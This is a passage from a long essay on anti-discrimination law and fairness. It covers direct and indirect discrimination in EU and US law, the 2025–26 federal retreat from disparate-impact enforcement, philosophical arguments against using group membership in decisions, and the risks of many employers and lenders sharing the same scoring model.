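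The company said it had raised the meters to stop tampering and illegal connections, which were dangerous as well as costly. It produced no evidence of these and called them common knowledge. In other cases it had blamed them mainly on Roma.

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union left the final decision to a Bulgarian court but explained how to reach it. If the company had raised the meters because most residents were Roma, this was direct discrimination, even though it also affected their non-Roma neighbours. The remarks about Roma and the company's practice of hanging meters this high only in Roma districts were evidence of that. If the company had acted only because of tampering, the practice was neutral in form but put Roma at a particular disadvantage, so it was indirect discrimination unless the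 company could justify it. The disadvantage did not have to be serious or obvious, and nobody had to prove an ethnic motive.

Preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim. But the Bulgarian court had noted press reports of meters that suppliers can read remotely and that alert them to tampering, so there might well have been a less harmful way to achieve it. By mounting the meters high, the company also treated every household as a suspect, including those that had always paid. According to the European Court of Justice's press summary (2015), the practice seemed disproportionate even if there had been abuse in the district. The Bulgarian court never had to rule. The Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity* reports that the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height.

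McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the judgment redefined direct and indirect discrimination. It at least brought them close together, since the same placement of meters could be either, depending on why the company chose it. The distinction still matters to a defendant, because a company usually cannot justify direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

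### The US Constitution requires intent

*Griggs* interpreted a statute. Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., brought a similar claim under the Constitution. The force used a written test of verbal skills, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids official acts with a discriminatory purpose, and that the test did not violate it. A neutral law, the Court said, is not invalid simply because it affects more people of one race than of another. The justices worried that the opposite rule would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws, because these often burden poor people more, and a larger share of Black people than white people in the United States are poor.

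Knowing that a law will have an unequal effect does not amount to a discriminatory purpose either. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many state jobs when over 98% of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the law in 1979 because legislators had passed it to help veterans, not to keep women out.

Americans who want to challenge the unequal effects of a neutral government rule therefore need a statute that allows such a claim. The Black households in Chicago that received so many traffic-camera tickets could not win under the Constitution with statistics alone. Title VII and the statute on age discrimination at work allow disparate-impact claims. In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does too. Congress expressly excluded such claims from its 2008 statute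 on genetic information. Individuals also cannot bring them under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers schools, hospitals and other programmes that receive federal money.

### Hidden motives or needless barriers

American lawyers disagree about what the doctrine is for. One view is that it catches people who discriminate deliberately and conceal it. An employer that wants no Black workers can choose a requirement that few Black applicants meet, without mentioning race. If the requirement has no use in the job, and the employer turns down an equally good alternative, a hidden motive becomes a likely explanation. Another view is that the doctrine imposes a duty to remove needless barriers, whatever the employer's motive.

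These readings lead to different results for an employer with innocent motives. If the doctrine only serves to uncover hidden intent, such an employer should win. Duke Power lost in *Griggs*, although the courts had found no intent to discriminate. Hart (2011), in *From Wards Cove to Ricci*, concludes that the *Griggs* Court saw intentional discrimination as hard to prove and only part of the problem. Seicshnaydre (2007), in *Stuck on State of Mind*, argues from *Griggs* that the state of mind of people who exclude others should matter less.

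The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the federal government, makes the fullest case that the doctrine is about hidden intent in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office points out that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and facilities and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That history is good reason to suspect the company, but it is weaker support for the office's reading of the decision, because the Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it.

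The wording of the 1991 amendment better fits a duty to remove barriers, since it does not mention intent. Title VII also allows damages for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact alone, which makes sense if the employer has to change its practice but has not necessarily done anything blameworthy. European law is clearer, because after *CHEZ* a member state may not require an ethnic motive for a finding of indirect discrimination.

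A duty to remove needless barriers is close to fairness because it requires courts to ask whether a criterion is relevant to the decision and whether people have lost out for no good reason. Unlike fairness, however, it applies only when the criterion affects groups unequally. If Duke Power's diploma requirement had excluded equal shares of Black and white workers, capable people would still have lost jobs over an irrelevant criterion, but none of them would have had a claim. The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), observes that when a group's claim succeeds, everyone the barrier excluded benefits. If an employer drops a credit check that falls hardest on women and people of colour, a white man who once missed a student-loan payment can get the job too.

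### The federal retreat

The US government enforced the doctrine for about half a century and has now largely stopped. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC ordered its offices to close all complaints based on disparate impact by the end of the month, WIND-AM reported in *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*.

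Most of the formal changes came in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer credit, published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule changes the regulation's provisions on disparate impact and has been in force since 21 July. The bureau had proposed to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. In June, the Transportation Department limited its civil rights regulations to intentional discrimination, as Insurance Journal reported in *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

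In August the Federal Trade Commission, which had brought credit cases against car dealers, announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context (*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*). It will still bring claims against lenders for intentional discrimination.

Besides closing complaints, the EEOC's members voted two to one in July to propose ending the annual reports on employees' race and sex that larger companies have had to file since 1966. As Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, the agency has used these reports to choose its priorities and inform investigations. In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To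 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 28 October it also rescinded, with immediate effect, its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records.

None of this changes Title VII. American Banker notes in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that neither a president nor an agency can repeal a law that Congress passed. Workers can still sue under the 1991 test, and courts do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel.

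In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, published a reply, *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They accuse the federal government of misrepresenting the law and promise to keep enforcing their states' civil rights statutes, which the federal government cannot rewrite. They defend the doctrine both as a way to "smoke out" disguised discrimination and as a way to remove unjustified barriers.

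### The arguments over the retreat

The federal government's main objection is constitutional. It argues that fear of liability pushes employers to consider race in order to equalize outcomes across racial groups, and so compels the discrimination that the law is supposed to prevent. To avoid this, the Office of Legal Counsel would impose liability only where the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

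The FTC adds that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, which gives officials enormous discretion over whom to pursue. It cites Gail Heriot, a law professor who has not had to pay the $10,000 she promised to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. The agency also says that employers should not have to answer for disparities that arose elsewhere, that judges can already see through false excuses in cases of intentional discrimination, and that an unproven accusation of racism can ruin someone. It lists the four-fifths rule among several statistical methods it considers suspect.

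Defenders of the doctrine reply that it prohibits unjustified practices rather than statistical differences. The executive order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, but the Congressional Research Service reports that a statistical disparity alone does not create liability and that observers find these cases difficult to prove. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a statement by a group of former EEOC officials, who point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They argue that *Callais*, a case about drawing electoral districts by race, has little to do with hiring.

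Heriot's challenge is a good objection to the view that unequal effects alone prove discrimination. It is a weaker objection to the legal test, which requires a substantial effect and then lets the employer justify the requirement. But if nearly every requirement has a substantial unequal effect, much depends on how strictly courts assess the justification.

The Office of Legal Counsel would treat aptitude tests, background checks and high-school diplomas as presumptively job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. This very lenient standard is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job-related. Duke Power required a diploma or an aptitude test, and its vice president had a plausible reason for both. The company would probably have won under the office's standard, yet Congress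 wrote the 1991 amendment partly to endorse the decision against it.

The former officials also worry about automated hiring. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether a screening system excludes people without good reason. The doctrine is particularly useful for systems that, like the British medical school's program, may mark down a group without anyone intending it. Federal agencies used to warn employers, landlords and lenders that they could be liable for the unequal effects of such systems, but have removed that guidance from their websites.

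The government's case is stronger on credit than on employment. Congress never wrote a disparate-impact test into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims. An applicant from group B who was refused a car loan would have to persuade a court that the regulators' current reading of the Act is wrong. If the loan was for a house, the applicant could instead rely on the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

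## Why using group membership is often prohibited

The law forbids lenders and employers to use an applicant's group membership in many decisions, even though it is often useful to them. There are seven main arguments for such a ban. All of them are reasonably good arguments for banning decisions based on prejudice or guesswork. A harder test is whether they also justify banning the use of generalisations that are true.

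### Three accurate generalisations

In *Manhart*, a Los Angeles utility deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay for her pension than from a comparable man's, because mortality tables and its own records showed that women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted the generalisation as true, but called it "an insufficient reason" for disadvantaging people it did not fit. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay without receiving the longer pension that the extra deductions were meant to fund.

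The utility objected that if both sexes paid the same, men would subsidise women. The Court replied that subsidies are common in group insurance, where healthy workers pay for unhealthy ones and single workers help fund the pensions of married ones. The utility itself ran a death-benefit plan with equal contributions, which favoured men because they die earlier on average. In 1983 the Court extended the rule to pension payments, so an American employer also cannot take equal contributions and then pay women less each month.

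European insurers lost a similar argument in 2011. A 2004 EU directive required them to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged Belgium's exemption for life insurance. Juliane Kokott, an advocate general (a lawyer who advises the court before it rules), recommended striking the exemption down. Kokott (2010) argued in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* that insurers were using sex as a substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as work, eating habits and drug use, because sex was easier to record.

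The Court of Justice reached the same result for a narrower reason in *Test-Achats* (2011). The directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim. The exemption ended on 21 December 2012.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) confirmed that the ruling did not affect the use of age. A careful 19-year-old driver can therefore still pay more than a careless 40-year-old. The Commission also thought that employers' pension schemes could keep paying men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it, a practice the US Supreme Court had forbidden in 1983.

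### Relevance and choice

The most familiar argument is that a decision should depend only on what is relevant to its purpose. Race and sex don't affect whether someone can do a job or repay a loan, so they shouldn't affect the decision. Irrelevance is one of four criteria the US Supreme Court has used to decide which traits deserve special protection under the Constitution, according to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. The others are immutability, a history of discrimination and political powerlessness.

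But a trait that does not affect performance can still predict it. Hinsch separates two meanings of relevance. Ambition is relevant to a job because it helps cause good work, whereas sex may be relevant only because it correlates with something else. A defender of the argument can insist that a trait is relevant only if it helps cause performance, as Kokott did. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Manhart* when it noted that men died younger partly because they smoked more.

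This standard would exclude many ordinary predictors, since owning three credit cards does not in itself make anyone insolvent. It also gives the wrong result when other people are prejudiced. *Discrimination*, Sangiuliano's entry in a philosophy encyclopedia, describes a restaurant owner who would lose customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race then affects profits, but refusing to hire those people is still discrimination. Conversely, a customer's star sign is irrelevant to running a restaurant, but legislatures have not prohibited discrimination based on it.

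The argument about relevance is strongest when the decision-maker has better evidence available. In the loan example, applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, so a lender that knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about repayment from their group. The utility in *Manhart* also had other evidence, but was selective about what it used. American figures for 1949–51 showed that a 20-year-old man could expect to live to 70.9 if he was married but only to 60.6 if he was divorced. That gap was much wider than the one between men and women, but the 14.84% surcharge depended only on sex.

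Another argument is that people should not lose out because of something they did not choose and cannot change, such as their race or sex. Kokott relied partly on this argument. She thought it would plainly be wrong for a health insurer to base premiums on skin colour, even though skin colour affects the risk of skin cancer, and she saw sex as equally inseparable from the person.

Nobody chooses to be talented either, yet employers may prefer talented applicants. The law also protects religion and often marital status, though people can change both. A defender can account for religion by extending protection to traits that people should not *have* to change. Sangiuliano describes the philosopher Sophia Moreau's idea of deliberative freedom, which is people's freedom to decide where to live, whom to associate with and how to appear in public without always having to count a trait such as their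 religion as a disadvantage.

The answer for talent has to be different, namely that the job requires it. But this is the argument about relevance again, and it has the same difficulty with accurate predictions.

### Judging people as individuals

In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court argued mainly that Title VII protects individuals. Each person is entitled to a decision based on their own qualities, and a group's average is not a quality of any particular member. The Court said that an employer may require height for a job but may not turn away a tall woman because women are shorter on average.

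Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), replied that decisions which look individual also rest on generalisations. In the loan example, the lender generalises from credit scores. It refuses 14 people in group B who would have repaid, because most people with their scores would not. If that is acceptable, using sex cannot be wrong simply because it generalises. Justice Blackmun had a related doubt about *Manhart*, because an employer can test whether an applicant can do a job, but nobody can find out in advance when a particular employee will die.

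Philosophers have therefore tried to define treating someone as an individual in a way that does not require avoiding generalisations. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says it means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. By that definition, an employer who looks at an applicant's sex and ignores her record fails to treat her as an individual. But Hinsch points out that sex may still predict something once everything else is in the model, and in that case the definition gives no reason to leave it out.

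Eidelson (2015) argues that decision-makers must give proper weight to the evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and must not assume that she will choose as others in her group have. An employer who refuses to promote a woman because women leave their careers more often than men fails this test, and I think this best explains why she has a grievance.

 It helps less with pensions, because people don't choose when to die, although they do choose whether to smoke.

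### Disrespect

Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that treating someone worse because of a trait can demean them, whatever the decision-maker intended. On her view, the decision publicly marks the person as inferior if people with that trait have a history of exclusion and the decision-maker has power over the person. Sangiuliano gives the example of an employer who dismisses a woman because of the number of syllables in her surname. This is arbitrary, but it does not demean her as dismissing her for her sex would.

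According to Eidelson, the disrespect lies in the decision-maker's thinking, when they give one person's interests less weight than another's without good reason. One of Sangiuliano's examples supports the idea that disrespect matters even when it causes no harm. A sexist employer dismisses a woman and convinces her that her work was poor. Nobody learns his real motive, and she soon finds a better-paid job. She is no worse off, but he still seems to have wronged her.

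Both versions have difficulties. If a tourist means no harm but unknowingly says something insulting in a foreign language, and nobody is hurt, it is hard to see why the conventional meaning of the words should make saying them wrong. Eidelson's version avoids this problem, but it has trouble explaining why using group statistics in good faith would be wrong. A pension manager may care about women's interests as much as men's and still think that each sex should cover its own costs. Blackmun called life expectancy a "nonstigmatizing" factor.

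Hellman can reply with a comparison to race. In 1973, a white baby in the United States could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, so a life insurer could have used accurate tables to charge Black customers more. Some states had banned that practice since the 19th century, and few people today would defend it by citing the tables. Accuracy does not remove the insult when the history is bad enough. But this reply makes the argument depend on history, so the argument is weaker against the utility's pension charges, and weaker still against higher car insurance premiums for men.

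### Disadvantage that accumulates

Some traits put people at a disadvantage in many areas of life. Someone whom employers reject because of race has less money for rent and a weaker credit record, and may then face landlords and lenders who also count race against them. A decision-maker who uses such a trait adds to the disadvantages these people already have. Hinsch stresses the difference between rejection by a few employers and rejection nearly everywhere. He even says that one employer's isolated preference for men would be unfair to women but would not be the specific wrong of discrimination.

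Moreau describes how accumulated disadvantage lowers a group's standing. Its members have less power, other people take their complaints less seriously, and institutions suit other groups' needs. The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan argues that the purpose of discrimination law is to narrow the gaps in advantage between groups, so that their members have more freedom and wellbeing.

One objection is that a single firm's decisions hardly change a group's position in society, so it is unclear why the firm, and not the government, should answer for that position. The reply is that a rule binding every firm can change their combined effect even if no single firm can, as with pollution. Khaitan also limits the duty to cases where it would not burden the firm unduly. Another objection is harder to answer: the argument justifies protecting only disadvantaged groups, whereas the law also protects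 men and white people. The argument supports the result in *Manhart*, because women already earned less than men on average, but it does not support equal car insurance premiums. Hinsch notes that women cause fewer accidents on average but pay the same as men because insurers must ignore sex.

A group's disadvantage can also grow because people respond to the treatment they expect, as in Coate and Loury's model of training. Suppose a skilled job is worth $10,000 more than an unskilled one. An employer who trusts northerners gives the skilled job to 90% of those with training and 40% of those without. Training raises a northerner's chances by 50 percentage points, so it is worth $5,000. Because the employer doubts southerners, it demands a nearly perfect test result from them, which 30% of those with training and 5% of those without achieve. Training is worth only $2,500 to southerners, so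 fewer of them train, which makes the employer's doubts seem justified.

If the employer had to apply one standard to everyone, training would be worth the same to both groups, and equally able groups would train at the same rate. (That rate might still be low if the standard were very strict.)

This argument covers only qualities that people can acquire. Charging people more for a pension does not make them live longer, so the argument does not count against the utility. It also assumes that the groups start out equally able to train, which may be false if southerners went to worse schools. But it applies to a large share of decisions about jobs, education and credit, and it counts against accurate generalisations, such as the employer's belief about southerners, as well as false ones.

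### A rule that people can follow

Another argument defends the ban as a general policy, even though it sometimes gives a poor result. Prejudice can make a generalisation look sounder than it is. If most uses of race or sex in hiring do harm, and prejudice makes employers bad at picking out the harmless ones, a ban will do less harm than asking every employer to judge each case. Sangiuliano attributes an argument of this kind to the philosopher Richard Arneson. A ban is also easier to enforce, because an investigator can check whether an employer took sex into account without having to check its mortality tables.

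A drawback of the ban is that it also covers generalisations that nobody disputes. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in *Manhart*, pointed out that insurers had used separate actuarial tables for men and women since at least 1843, and he thought it irrational to assume that Congress had meant to outlaw them. In his view, the risk of error was small, and ignoring the difference would come at male employees' expense.

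A legislature can write exceptions in advance where it has good evidence for them, or it can refuse to, as Congress did when it debated the Equal Pay Act in 1963. A congressman proposed letting employers pay one sex less if its members demonstrably cost more to employ. The Act's supporters answered that employers could look directly at whatever caused the extra cost, such as absence from work, and Congress rejected the proposal.

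The European directive shows how a conditional exception can spread. States could let insurers use sex only if it was a determining factor, the price differences were proportionate, and accurate data were published and kept up to date. By 2011 every member state allowed insurers to use sex in life insurance. This may only mean that the data were good, but the general rule against using sex then had little effect on life insurance.

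### Why age is different

Accuracy cannot explain why insurers may use age but not sex, since the figures for sex were accurate too. Choice cannot explain it either, because nobody chooses their date of birth. The Commission reasoned that two people of different ages are not in a comparable situation when they buy life insurance, but the utility could have made the same argument about men and women.

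Kokott gave a better reason: age changes. Anyone who lives long enough is young and later old, so age-based prices cost each person money at one stage of life and save them money at another. Sex does not change in this way, so a woman who pays more into a pension fund than a man does will not later pay his lower rate. Young drivers also do not carry their disadvantage through life, and a high premium does not mark them as inferior. Age-based premiums are therefore acceptable under the arguments about disrespect and accumulated disadvantage. Those arguments may also explain why legislators restrict the use of age more tightly in employment, since a 58-year-old whom employers keep rejecting will not later benefit from being young.

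Neither argument explains why European insurers are not allowed to charge men more than women for car insurance. Explaining that ban requires either the case for a simple rule or the belief that sorting people by sex is wrong in itself. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) reviews accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, and doubts that any single account can succeed. He finds that all three explain ordinary direct discrimination better than indirect or algorithmic discrimination.

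### Anticlassification and antisubordination

American lawyers group these arguments under two views of what anti-discrimination law is for. Anticlassification is the view that it exists to stop decision-makers from sorting people by protected characteristics, and antisubordination is the view that it exists to end the inferior social standing of certain groups.

Owen Fiss made the classic case for antisubordination in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). He objected that a rule against arbitrary classification mainly tests whether a trait fits the purpose of a decision, so it offers little protection when the fit is good or when a harmful policy never mentions a group. He proposed that courts strike down state practices that worsen or perpetuate the position of specially disadvantaged groups, above all Black Americans.

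The arguments about relevance, choice and individual judgment support anticlassification because they apply to people of every race and sex. The argument for a simple rule also supports anticlassification, while the argument about accumulated disadvantage supports antisubordination. The argument about disrespect can support either view. Eidelson's version protects anyone whose interests a decision-maker discounts, while Hellman's depends on a group's history and on who holds power. The argument about training mostly helps groups that employers already doubt, but its remedy is a single standard for everyone.

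Anticlassification and antisubordination both condemn racially segregated schools, which sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. The two views disagree about neutral rules such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, which would not trouble someone who cared only about classification. Someone who cared only about subordination would see little wrong in charging Mr James 75 pence to swim. The views also disagree about measures that sort people in order to help a disadvantaged group. *Manhart* leans towards anticlassification, since the Court focused on "fairness to individuals rather than fairness to classes".

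In *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, Balkin and Siegel (2003) argue that the two views are less separate than they look, because ideas about subordination influence what people count as a classification. *Manhart* contains an example. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had let General Electric leave pregnancy out of its disability insurance. The Court reasoned that the policy did not classify by sex, because it separated pregnant women from "nonpregnant persons", who included both sexes. Blackmun thought distinguishing *Manhart* on this ground was "just too easy". Congress overturned the General Electric decision later in 1978. The dispute could not be settled by the word "classification" and depended largely on whether one saw the policy as holding women back.

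Some judges fit neither view. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, finds that the justices with the deciding votes have worried mainly about social division, which has led them to support some race-conscious programmes and oppose others. According to Chien and colleagues, computer scientists have concentrated on anticlassification and neglected antisubordination.

### Whether the lists identify the wrong

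Anticlassification needs a list of traits, and Hinsch argues that no such list identifies what is wrong with discrimination. Besides the charge of circularity, he argues that a trait can explain why someone lost out without explaining why the loss was wrong. He holds that discrimination is wrong because it imposes an unreasonable burden on people with a certain trait. A burden can be unreasonable because the prediction behind it is poor, or because its consequences are too harsh for what the decision-maker gains. On this view, whether a trait is an acceptable basis for a decision depends on the decision's purpose.

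Scoring systems make this criticism more pressing because a model can combine dozens of features and so define a group that has no name or history of exclusion but still receives unfair scores. Brand (2022), in *AI and anti-discrimination law*, reports a similar argument by Sandra Wachter that algorithms create groups, such as dog owners and video gamers, that do not fit the law's focus on unchangeable traits. Lists of protected traits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Hinsch cites evidence, which he calls inconclusive, that women may be better credit risks than men, in which case ignoring sex prevents some women from getting loans. He adds that a trait left out of a model can usually be inferred from other data.

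Hinsch would ask instead whether a score predicts equally well in every group, and whether the burdens it imposes are proportionate and socially just. Under that approach, decision-makers may use sex if it is predictive, so the utility in *Manhart* would have had a much stronger case.

Defenders of lists of protected traits can answer that a list can be useful without defining what makes discrimination wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen restricts discrimination to socially salient traits, meaning those that affect how people treat one another in many areas of life. He calls worse treatment because of such a trait, when it is part of a widespread and harmful or disrespectful pattern, "a good, but fallible, indicator" of wrongdoing. On Hinsch's own account, discrimination is wrong because rejections accumulate, which would give legislators good reason to list the traits for which rejections have accumulated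 most.

The argument for a simple rule also supports listing the characteristics that decision-makers may not use. A recruiter can follow an instruction to ignore sex much more easily than one to avoid unreasonable burdens. The law already requires the more difficult judgment for neutral rules, since indirect discrimination must be justified. Hinsch cites a clause in Germany's equality act of 2006, which accepts a legitimate aim pursued by proportionate means as a justification, as a sign that lawmakers share his misgivings. But that clause is a defence to indirect discrimination and does not generally permit an employer to base decisions directly on sex.

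These answers are less help to people whose disadvantage is new or unlisted. Hinsch gives the example of a low credit rating caused by moving house often, which hurts a poor person far more than a well-paid professional. If every lender used the same score, frequent movers could be refused loans everywhere, and under most lists they would have no claim unless they came disproportionately from a protected group.

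## What fairness asks beyond protected groups

If every lender refuses a frequent mover, whether she has been treated unfairly depends on what "unfair" means. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of complaint, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* applies his distinction to automated decisions. A comparative complaint is that the lender treated someone else better, and a non-comparative one is that it treated her worse than it should have, however it treated others. Fairness covers both kinds, but discrimination law deals almost entirely with comparative ones.

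### Five meanings of fairness

The most familiar meaning of fairness is that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. A loan officer breaks this rule by approving one applicant and refusing another whose finances are the same. A scoring model usually avoids this, because the same inputs produce the same score. But it may still score two equally reliable borrowers differently because one pays by card and the other in cash.

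The rule that like people should be treated alike gives limited guidance because, as the legal scholar Peter Westen pointed out in 1982, people are alike only in relation to some purpose. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) give the example of a tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike as candidates for a widget factory but not for a men's basketball team. Sometimes it even seems fair to ignore a relevant difference. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon. People are more likely to object to extra checks on a few passengers than to scans for everyone.

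John Broome proposed a more exact account in 1990. When several people have claims to a good, fairness requires satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to the person, not just a reason why the good would help her. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) give the example of Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. He should pay them 10 and 30, which is half of each debt. Broome's formula is strictly comparative, so under it, paying 5 and 15 and keeping the rest would be just as fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him accepting that fairness can be "perfectly achieved" when nobody gets anything. Wintein and Heilmann find this incomplete and add a requirement to satisfy the claims as far as possible. The added requirement takes priority if the two conflict.

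Broome's account works well for an official who divides home care among people entitled to it. Under this account, it would be unfair for the official to give a friend's mother extra hours, or for a program to cut one patient's hours because of an error about her condition. The account is less useful for jobs and loans, since an applicant usually has no claim to an employer's vacancy or a bank's money.

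Fairness can also mean following a proper procedure, which includes deciding for relevant reasons, giving people a hearing and correcting errors. A manager fails this standard by choosing a candidate before the interviews, or by refusing to check whether a referee confused the candidate with another employee. An automated system may fail it because an applicant has nobody to talk to and nobody can explain what counted against her. Some philosophers add that a machine cannot appreciate the moral side of a decision, and that certain decisions therefore need a human.

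Equal opportunity is a broader demand. John Rawls, as quoted in *Towards Just AI Systems*, required positions to be "open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity". He meant that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Someone who held this view would object to a recruiter hiring through friends, or to a screening program rewarding unpaid internships that only some families can afford. But Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, so his principle does not directly establish what a firm owes an applicant.

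The last meaning of fairness is a just distribution. Rawls allowed economic inequalities only if they worked "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". A shopkeeper who charges more to people without a car, because they cannot shop elsewhere, makes the distribution worse, and software can do the same. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, describes an American online store that charged more in the countryside, where customers had no rival shop nearby. People there were poorer on average, so the poor tended to pay more, probably without anyone intending it. Yet the store treated like cases alike, in that location determined everyone's price.

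### Four kinds of case

These meanings produce different verdicts, and none of them matches the law on discrimination.

| Case | Discriminatory? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk puts someone else's bankruptcy in an applicant's file | No | Yes |
| A manager rejects at noon a candidate she would have accepted at nine | No | Yes, though Creel and Hellman disagree |
| An employer picks its new accountant by lottery | No | Disputed |
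| An insurer uses accurate figures to charge men and women different premiums | Yes, in the EU | Disputed |
| An employer denies a woman promotion because other women have left | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital interviews two surgeons and hires the better qualified | No | No |

The clerk's error is the simplest case because the lender acted on false information. Discrimination law would not cover it unless, for example, clerks made more such errors with foreign names.

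The lottery is harder to judge. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, contrasts contests of skill with random draws between people whose claims are equal. A draw seems fair when two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Accountants applying for a job expect a contest, and the best candidate will feel cheated by a draw, but the employer did not owe her the job. Her grievance is much stronger if the advertisement promised to appoint the most qualified person and she spent a week preparing. If the candidates are equally good, whoever loses the draw has little to complain about.

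Accurate sex-based premiums are arguably fair because each group pays for its own expected costs, though the US Supreme Court rejected that argument for pensions in *Manhart*.

In the loan example, the lender refuses 20 people who would have repaid, 14 in group B and 6 in group A. All 20 lost a loan through the same kind of mistake. The 14 in group B might win a claim of indirect discrimination, while the 6 in group A have the same complaint as individuals but no such claim.

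### Refused everywhere by the same model

Creel and Hellman imagine a thousand employers, each with its own odd hiring criteria. One might interview only people with purple shoelaces, and another might hire only those who enjoy puns. An applicant rejected by one can try the next. But if they all buy the same screening program, an applicant who fails its odd criteria is rejected by every employer. In 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same supplier, HireVue.

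Creel and Hellman first argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. An algorithm's decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained, because an algorithm follows rules. A refusal might do no good for the public or the applicant, but most lenders have no duty to serve either. The remaining possibility is that the lender's method serves its own aims badly. That would wrong the applicant only if the lender owed her a duty to pursue its profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. They make exceptions for broken promises and for settings such as criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate.

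This argument is persuasive about efficiency, but a lender can owe an applicant some care without owing her efficiency. If a clerk wrongly records a bankruptcy in her file, her complaint is that the lender invited her to apply, collected her details and then failed to read them properly, not that it will earn less. The candidate the manager rejected at noon has a similar but weaker complaint.

The argument changes when many firms share a model. Models often pick up accidental patterns in their training data, which is called overfitting. One program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. If the few graduates of Williams College in a lender's records all happened to default, a model may give lower scores to everyone from Williams. If one lender refuses a graduate because of this, she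 can borrow elsewhere. If every lender uses the model, or if rivals train separate models on the same records, she may not be able to borrow at all.

Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans requires a justification, whatever group they belong to. Arbitrary decisions cannot provide one. Even when a model is accurate, which offers some justification, the lender's profit may not be enough to justify a nearly total exclusion. Passing a statistical test of equal treatment between groups does not solve the problem, because a model can pass and still misjudge the same person every time.

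In the loan example, if every lender uses the same score, all 20 of the reliable borrowers who were refused go without credit. If a second lender's score made mistakes at the same rates but independently of the first, about 14 of the 20 would get a loan there. After a third such lender, about two would still have no loan.

Creel and Hellman would break up monopolies in screening software. They also recommend randomness, because separate companies may train on the same data. Several models often perform equally well overall while disagreeing about individuals. In their example, 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. Two models each find nine of them, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If the software picks a model at random for each decision, both Juan and Alice will get interviews somewhere, and no employer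 ends up with a worse shortlist.

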